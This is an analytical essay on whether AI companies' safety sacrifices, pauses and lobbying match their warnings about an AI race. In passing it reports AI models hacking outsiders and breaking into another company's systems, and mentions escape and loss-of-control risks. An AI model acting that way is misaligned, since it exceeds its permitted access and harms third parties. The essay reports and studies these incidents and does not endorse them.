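Some sacrifices cost money without slowing anybody down. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. The government then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could keep military contractors from using Claude, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic told a court that the designation might cost it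 billions of dollars in sales that year. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle, and it counts against the idea that the company just tells Washington what it wants to hear. The dispute also brought Claude a burst of new users, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused.

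Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this policy would cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars. The policy also makes Claude harder for Chinese developers to copy, so a company interested only in its lead might do the same.

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman had ruled out a public listing in 2026. Altman said the company had a lot to do to meet the demands of safety and alignment. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) also reported that he called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. OpenAI put off raising a large sum, judging by the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed two months later. It may also have avoided some pressure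 from shareholders to grow quickly. But private investors could still fund OpenAI, and a company with heavy losses has other reasons to keep its accounts private. The decision did not commit OpenAI to delay training or releasing any model.

Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is harder to fake. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. After studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the change, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

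Access like this requires Anthropic to give up some secrecy and staff time but almost none of its lead. It is useful as evidence because Anthropic cannot control the findings. In a separate review that October, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but called Anthropic's own risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. The finding about speed is more ambiguous, because news that a company is improving its models twice as fast alarms people who fear AI but also attracts investors. METR published that finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

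### Promises that companies broke or loosened

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over four years. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added computing power. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would be a tenth of it after one year and a fortieth after three. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing even the promised amount. OpenAI broke up the team that month. A company would have to give up computing power to use a lead for alignment, so this is the most damaging part of OpenAI's record.

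In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its policy on dangerous capabilities. The new policy lets it loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the danger. It also said it would keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

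The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse, because refusing to help with a weapon prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. It doesn't work for loss of control, because a second AI that escapes its makers adds a danger of its own, however careless the first company was.

Google DeepMind made a similar exception two months earlier. Its safety framework recommended some precautions for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. Google would still be following its beliefs if it thought its caution was useless without everyone else's, but a condition like this cannot show that Google would accept a disadvantage.

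There is less public evidence that xAI and Meta made sacrifices for safety. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in the same month that he registered xAI. In 2025 xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety policy by about three months. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download, but keeping a model private also protects it from competitors. Meta was also planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

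Anthropic's change was the most important, because its promise had been the strongest. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for that model to exclude theft by some employees. In February 2026 it published a third version of the policy, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause and added regular public risk reports with outside review. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. According to *Time*, it still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe.

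The new condition turns the argument for staying ahead into a company rule, under which Anthropic will stop for safety if it has a lead to give up. Someone who sincerely believes the argument might well prefer this rule to the earlier, stricter promise. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made that promise and had less to lose by keeping it.

The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic dropped the commitment in the same month it first had Mythos-class models. It is unclear whether the old policy would have held those models back, because Anthropic restricted them for their skill at cyberattacks, for which the policy had set no firm threshold.

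### Amodei and Calvin compare lists

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, questioned on 19 October 2026 whether Anthropic's conduct matched its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's nine examples and the reply Amodei gave two days later.

Four of Calvin's examples were about speed. Anthropic had deals for $500 billion worth of computing and a team designing its own chips. Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and Anthropic was using a great deal of computing power to speed up its own research. Two were about rules: the policy change of February 2026, and a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. The other three were about its dealings with government. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration,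 not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place" and circulated a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei answered by listing nine decisions from the same year that he said had been very costly: Anthropic's part in California's safety law SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons, the Mythos delay, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Pentagon dispute, support for export controls, the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, the company's detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. He called Calvin's examples about speed ordinary business that predated his own September call for pacing, and defended the rule changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic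 could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot through its decisions, and he did not think any of them were schemes. But he thought other considerations, some not visible to the public, had in several cases forced it to decide as it did.

We learn little from comparing the number of items on the two lists, nine each, because most of them measure different things. Amodei mostly listed money, customers and political goodwill that Anthropic had given up, while Calvin partly listed ways in which it had gone faster. The Mythos delay is the only item on Amodei's list that clearly involved giving up part of Anthropic's lead, and it was a delay in selling a model.

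Amodei's defence that the investments came before September is also weak. In January he had already estimated that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors, and written about using a lead to slow down slightly. Someone with those beliefs might still have bought the chips to stay ahead of China or OpenAI, but the purchases would then have been part of racing, regardless of their date.

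At the double speed in METR's estimate, a company makes as much progress in six months as it would have made in a year at the old pace. If it stopped completely for six of those 26 weeks, it would still make 40 weeks' worth of progress in the other 20, about 50% more than it would have made in all 26 weeks at the old pace.

### A delayed training run and a 14-day wait

Amodei's November essay announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic delayed it because it wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference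 to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. We can't tell how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the problems were, but judging by their number, it seems to have trained earlier models behind much weaker defences than it now thinks necessary.

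Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. It is between an eighth and a quarter of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which he says is usually 6 to 12 months at most.

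Outsiders cannot easily tell what Anthropic would have done without the pause. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing, an employee would probably expose it. METR's evaluators might be able to settle the question if Anthropic shows them its earlier training schedule.

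Amodei's other measure applies to every future model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. He intends the wait as a small step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks should start at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it describes the wait as an experiment.

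### When safety pays

Amodei hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's example, and he relies partly on recruits to bring this about. Many of them join because of a particular practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

If this is right, Anthropic's good practices are more useful but weaker evidence of its sincerity. The mechanism works only when a practice attracts recruits or customers, and a company that cared only about recruits and customers would adopt it too. If sincere companies are four times as likely as insincere ones to make a sacrifice that brings no reward, seeing a company make one lowers the chance that the company is insincere from 50% to 20%. If the sacrifice also attracts talented engineers, perhaps 75%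 of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would make it, and seeing it lowers that chance only to about 44%.

Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice because they think the company wants to hear it, so rivals could overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

The table lists the main sacrifices with the benefits that came, or could have come, with them.

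| Act | What it cost | What the company gained or kept | Did it slow work on stronger models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022–23 | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | A year of research on the model | No sign of it |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | Up to four months of general sales | Trust from security customers; less for rivals to copy | No sign of it |
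| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a threat to billions in sales | Public sympathy and new users | No |
| OpenAI decides not to list in 2026 | Money from public investors, for now | Privacy, and less pressure from shareholders | No sign of it |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators, autumn 2026 | Some secrecy and staff time | Credibility with governments and recruits | No |
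| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks on its next model | Better protection for its most valuable property | Slightly |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research | Some research speed after each new model | A working example of a rule it wants for everyone | Slightly |

The biological safeguards on Amodei's list look better by this standard than most of the other items. Constantin reports that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to win customers away from Anthropic. The safeguards also protect the company from blame for a catastrophe, but most companies would not turn away paying scientists to get that protection.

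Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, ABC News reported, less than two weeks after they began trading. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have welcomed a company that looked less likely to cause a disaster. Still, it is hard to argue that the announcement hurt Anthropic in the market.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in June Anthropic asked the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing unless others agree, and one about to sell shares benefits from looking responsible. But it also takes a risk, since few investors like to hear that a company's main activity should perhaps stop.

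### How much time the pauses buy

Two groups have estimated the effect of a waiting period using versions of the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. For the project, Lifland estimated the median delay, across a wide range of possible futures, to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone.

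| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | Not given separately | Not given separately | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | Not given |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay up to different milestones. Each new AI model brings another wait, so the delay grows as takeoff continues. The estimates are close because both come from the same underlying model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

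A company that waits 60 days before using a new model loses much less than 60 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind. Suppose the previous model makes research three times as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one makes it four times as fast. During the wait, the company does 180 days of unaided human work instead of 240. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days of work in 15 days. So each wait sets the company back 15 days, and waiting on eight such models would set it back 120. These numbers are invented, but they show why a wait is less effective when a company releases models in small, frequent steps. Each new model is then only a little better than the last, so the company gives up little by not using it.

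For his figures, Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier.

The training delay gains even less time by this measure. Lifland estimates that it sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and training existing models further, and the postponed run can use what they learn.

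Anthropic says it wanted the delay so that it could finish security and alignment work before training a more dangerous model, and two or three days is a poor measure of that benefit. If the work would otherwise have come too late, postponing the run was valuable even if superintelligence arrives on almost the same date. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. Doing so while OpenAI is catching up would be better evidence of its intentions than the first six weeks.

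All these estimates depend on assumptions that could be badly wrong. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed the assumption about how fast AI gets better at judging whether a research result has real value or just scores well on a test. In the original model, this skill improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Lowering the figure to 0.5 delayed the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. That is several times as long as the delay from any wait that Amodei has proposed.

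Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of a year, and a 60-day wait about a third of a year. In September, Amodei wanted an extra year or two.

### Whether 14 days is too few

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the waits. He calculated that six 14-day waits would add 84 days if Anthropic trained six more generations of Claude before it lost the power to stop its AI, and if no progress happened during the waits. He thought six generations might be a gross overestimate, and that the real gain would be smaller because research would continue during the waits. He also objected that Amodei wants longer waits but will not adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. In Häggström's view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take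 every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, The Straits Times reported. Lifland, who wants a complete pause, calls the 14-day wait non-negligible and thinks it is good to practise the technique. Nobody has much experience of keeping a powerful model away from the researchers who would most like to use it. Anthropic could learn how to define forbidden research and catch violations before a government imposes a longer wait on everybody. This defence will be more convincing if Anthropic publishes what it learns and lengthens the wait.

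Häggström's moral principle is persuasive if stopping would delay the disaster, which defenders of the lead-based argument deny. A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated their view with a guess that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if another leading company does. On those numbers, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone, unless its example raised the 60% figure by more than 20 points. This conclusion depends on the 20-point gap, which critics of Anthropic dispute. If the gap is 2 points, Anthropic's example needs to raise the rivals' chance of a good outcome by only a little over 2 points for stopping to be worthwhile.

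Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement complaining that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2026) was less sure that building AI more safely than the competition is wrong, but he argued that a company which takes on that responsibility also has to do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

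It may also be too early to expect a large sacrifice. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the critic CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. Shulman and the *AI 2040* supplement also think that time is most valuable near that point. On this view, the small sacrifices before 2026 are weak evidence about sincerity. But the plan needs a lead at that point, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month.

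A company's lead also limits how long it can wait alone without falling behind. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI adopts no wait. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use about two months of the lead before AI research was fully automated, and all of it before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait would use two weeks of the lead before the first milestone and four weeks before the second. If Anthropic's lead is actually less than a month, even 14 days could use most of it. So Anthropic chose a wait that probably wouldn't lose it first place. We would expect that choice both from a company that thinks it must stay ahead for everyone's sake and from one that just wants to stay ahead. The two kinds of company would choose differently if OpenAI agreed to match a 60-day wait, because a company that believed Amodei's warnings would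 then have little reason to stay at 14 days.

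## Whether positions on the lead match each company's business

A company that wants a lead for everyone's sake should sometimes lobby for a policy that hurts its own business, because the safest policy won't always be the most profitable. Nvidia, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all say that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. They disagree about how, and each usually recommends policies that would help it sell its products.

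In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The companies responded in March, soon after DeepSeek's cheap model had alarmed American investors. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reviews their responses and reports that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known. The article's writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

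### One export rule, three opinions

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule on the "diffusion" of AI that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China could buy almost none, and most other countries faced a cap.

Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, called the rule "misguided" and warned that it could derail economic growth worldwide, Dataconomy reported. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule. OpenAI took a position between the two. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed keeping the three groups but moving more countries into the top one and abolishing the caps on computing power. Two months later, OpenAI announced its data centre deal with the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries the rule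 had capped.

Anthropic's March submission went into more detail about chips. Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within earlier limits. It also wanted to tighten the rule that let buyers in the middle group order fewer than 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic sells no chips, so the controls would cost it little and would hold back its Chinese competitors.

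All three positions suit the companies that took them, but a difference over timing could also explain why Anthropic and Nvidia disagree. Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, talks about keeping the world's programmers on American technology for the long term. He said about half of all AI researchers are in China and that it would be a mistake not to have them build on American products (Fortune, 2025).

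Suppose Chinese chipmakers would need 12 years to match American chips if Nvidia kept selling to China, but only 8 if export controls forced Chinese customers to buy from them. If the decisive stage of AI comes in year 2, controls leave China short of chips. If it comes in year 10, China already has its own supply, which the United States cannot cut off. Someone who expects AI to develop like an ordinary industry could therefore sincerely agree with Huang.

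But one of Huang's arguments fits badly with his sales forecasts. In NDTV's *'Lunacy'*, he says that China already has the computing power it needs for major AI development. Yet Lim (2025) reported that he expected China to become a market worth about $50 billion within a couple of years. Customers would not spend that much on chips that added little. Nvidia had just taken a $5.5 billion loss on blocked sales. By October 2025, Huang said, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

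Amodei likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called such comparisons "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. Amodei made his remark about two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so he was willing to annoy an investor that also supplies Anthropic with chips. This was a small sacrifice, but a company lobbying purely for money might have avoided it.

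### What each company means by a lead

| Company | What it sells | What it wants from government | What an American lead means to it | Stated view of AI's dangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | Permission to sell to China; no early limits on open models | Programmers everywhere use American chips | Chips are nothing like nuclear weapons; open models carry some real risks |
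| Anthropic | Access to models it keeps private | Tighter chip controls, government testing, better security, more electricity | American models are months or years more capable than Chinese ones | AI may soon help people make biological weapons; powerful AI is a few years away at most |
| Meta and investors in open models | Advertising (Meta); shares in start-ups that use cheap models (investors) | Freedom to publish models and to learn from rivals' models | The world builds on American models | Concentrated power is the main danger, and wide access is the main protection |
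| OpenAI | Access to models it mostly keeps private | Relief from state laws, use of copyrighted work, help with financing | American AI has more users, data and computing power than Chinese AI | National security risks are real, but testing should be voluntary |

Only Anthropic uses "lead" in a sense that clearly supports the claim that a lead gives time for safety work. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone can download and modify them. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Meta argued that the world would settle on some open standard whether or not the United States took part, so the standard should be American. Meta made this argument two months before DeepSeek's success, so it did not invent the race with China in response to DeepSeek.

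The argument for publishing weights is about whose values and technology spread, but publishing them gives up most of the time that a lead could provide. If an American company builds a dangerous model six months before its Chinese rivals and publishes the weights after two months, its lead in that capability lasts two months. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama.

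In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered this kind of objection in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that developers could not align a single benevolent superintelligence, however much time they had, because people have conflicting values that no technology can satisfy at once. He thinks safety comes from a balance of power. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He also expects wide access to AI to improve cybersecurity, because defenders would use it to repair their systems.

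Someone who believes this has no use for a lead spent on alignment, so publishing models is consistent with Zuckerberg's stated beliefs. The lawyer example works because each lawyer can answer the other, but a person who releases a dangerous virus faces no equal opponent, and the victims may need months to make a vaccine. If one in ten million of Meta's roughly 3.6 billion users wanted to make such a virus and had an AI able to help, that would be 360 people. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, though he also says the risk calls for humility. His argument also doesn't cover an AI that obeys nobody, an objection Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute raised in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

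Meta's changes of direction are harder to explain by its beliefs about risk. In July 2025 Zuckerberg warned about the risks of open releases (Fortune, 2025), and in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. In August it announced that it would publish the weights of version 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meanwhile, one of its models had broken into another company's systems. If fear of misuse had persuaded Zuckerberg to keep models closed, the events of 2026 should have made him more cautious.

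He did have some new evidence on the other side, since Hugging Face had used open models to deal with its own break-in. But Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's and it wanted to regain momentum. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving its models away. Of the four companies, Meta provides the best evidence of a safety policy that followed the business.

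Zuckerberg also argued that delaying a release by even one month could put American leadership at significant risk, according to AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). A delayed release need not shrink a technical lead, as with Anthropic's Mythos models. But Zuckerberg wants developers to adopt American models before Chinese ones, and a delay matters much more if that is what leading means.

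Companies in other businesses reached the same conclusion about open models. In July 2026, 25 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a model after its release, but they opposed "premature restrictions". Nvidia benefits because everyone who runs an open model needs chips. Andreessen Horowitz benefits because the start-ups it funds can avoid paying for the most expensive models. Two other signatories, the French developer Mistral and the German developer Black Forest Labs, have a more obvious interest in publishing weights than in American leadership.

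### Race talk as a weapon against regulation

OpenAI's March 2025 submission is the strongest evidence for critics who think companies use the race to avoid rules. In it, Lehane listed four advantages that China had over the United States. Two were China's ability to mobilise resources and its foreign infrastructure programme. The other two were American state laws on AI and uncertain copyright law, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to act on both.

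He pointed to 781 AI bills in state legislatures and proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the federal government. In return, they would get relief from state rules on the safety of frontier models, along with other protection from liability. He also wanted tax credits, loans, government guarantees and faster environmental approval for data centres.

OpenAI argued that it should be allowed to use copyrighted work because the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unlimited data and Americans did not. Platformer's journalist found it absurd that America would lose the race by having to pay for data. OpenAI's argument would also justify exempting AI companies from almost any law that China does not enforce.

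OpenAI does not apply its "freedom to learn" consistently either. It wants to learn from authors' work without their permission, but in January 2025 it complained that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of its models, a practice called distillation. Zuckerberg, whose company is trying to catch up, defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Distillation does differ from learning from authors' work in that it can involve fraud. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic says that Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

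Academics began criticizing the description of AI as a race before these companies had much to sell. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned of three dangers in describing AI as a race for strategic advantage. The description alone could make countries feel insecure and reluctant to cooperate. If a real race followed, developers might neglect safety. If somebody won, the winner might hold too much power or provoke a conflict. They said little about companies' motives.

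ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* came closer to this charge. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and argued that people in the United States were using the idea to resist regulation. But he allowed, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that AI might at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. The evidence about China weakens the companies' argument whether or not they believe it, because a country has less reason to race against a rival that isn't racing.

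Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the view that governments should drop safety rules to win the AI race. This view assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. Abiri disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty. He also argues that unregulated AI would make the country less safe, because it would spread tools for propaganda and biological weapons and eventually produce systems that nobody could control.

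The first point is a strong argument against giving up permanent safety rules for a few months' advantage, but the percentages are hard to interpret because two models can score almost the same on an easy test when one is far better at hard tasks. The second point is weaker, because much of the research on rules and innovation that Abiri cites is about environmental regulation. Even if clean-air standards helped Tesla, that doesn't show that AI testing would help OpenAI.

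Arbel and Tokson collected examples of the argument. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European rules. The head of a technology trade group called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation important in the race against China, and advertisements for the ban said that China must not get the upper hand. Arbel and Tokson worry that the race gives "a convenient alibi" to companies that neglect safety.

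These lobbyists cite the race to oppose rules, but they may still believe in it. A better test is whether a company accepts the inconvenient measures a race would require. If the United States is in a contest like the Cold War, its AI companies should expect strict security, limits on foreign sales and government inspection of their models. Nvidia rejects the limits on sales. Meta rejects limits on publishing weights, although Zuckerberg offered to share unfinished models with the government and lend it engineers. Lehane supported a ban on Chinese equipment in data centres but wrote that controls on model weights, "if any", should leave room for American companies to spread their models.

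Anthropic accepted more of these burdens. It asked for security standards for companies like itself and said the government should require companies to test for serious national security risks if there was evidence of them. It told the White House that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was getting worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, which few companies would volunteer about a product they had just released.

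Anthropic also asked for policies that would be profitable for it. It wanted the United States to build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and federal agencies to find every task in which employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. Google, which sells cloud computing, objected to the burden of export rules on American cloud providers, according to Just Security. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

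### Safety talk as a bid for favourable rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company gets rules that serve its own interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies, so he also had an interest in the dispute.

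Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of following them is fixed. If a law cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in sales would spend 0.04% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in sales would spend all of its revenue. If Anthropic wanted to use regulation to get rid of small competitors, we would expect it to have supported laws that applied to all developers.

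California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If those duties cost a company $20 million a year, that would be less than 4% of its revenue. Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, which is another reason for Anthropic not to want them gone.

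A subtler charge is that Anthropic wants rules that are easy for it to follow. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but argues that his proposals for slowing down "all benefit Anthropic" and that he would revise them if they got in the company's way. Most of this is right. Outside evaluators would be a new burden for competitors but not for Anthropic, which had already committed to admitting them. A general slowdown and tighter chip controls would help Anthropic stay ahead.

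Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be much of a check, because he expects people who work at Anthropic for a fifth of what its staff earn to eventually apply for jobs there. The government requires banks to have supervisors in their offices, while Anthropic can withdraw its invitation to evaluators. This is a good reason to put evaluators under government authority, but it is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, because he also wants the government to require evaluators at every frontier company.

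Anthropic's support for SB 53 is only weak evidence of a sacrifice, because the company already published safety plans and the law mostly forced its competitors to do the same. But other companies that already published safety plans did not support the law. OpenAI, for example, asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic had also been lukewarm about SB 1047, a stricter bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The company asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it.

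### Preemption and the leaked bill

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is a better test of Anthropic's motives. A company that sells AI in every state would normally prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation, which would have freed Anthropic from state rules before any federal standard existed. He asked for a national transparency standard instead. Other AI companies and their investors were lobbying for preemption at the time, and his opposition angered the White House. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

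In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. It would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He also wrote that the draft left states in charge of protecting children and whistleblowers, and that some members of Congress would not vote for any bill without limits on state regulation.

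If that is right, Anthropic had stated its condition in advance and kept to it. But nobody outside the company could say what counts as "very strong", and Mowshowitz thought the draft was far from it. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Mowshowitz objected that frontier AI could do irreversible damage, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also thought the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen. To him, Anthropic seemed to be putting its business first.

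Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, because the government had declared it a supply-chain risk eight months earlier. A company would ask for a judge whether it feared an arbitrary government or wanted to protect its revenue, so the clause is weak evidence of motive.

The draft also took its definition of dangerous outcomes from California's SB 53, which counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz argued that the break-in at Hugging Face had since shown why lower thresholds were reasonable and made them easier to get adopted. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, and promised to make the states' role clearer.

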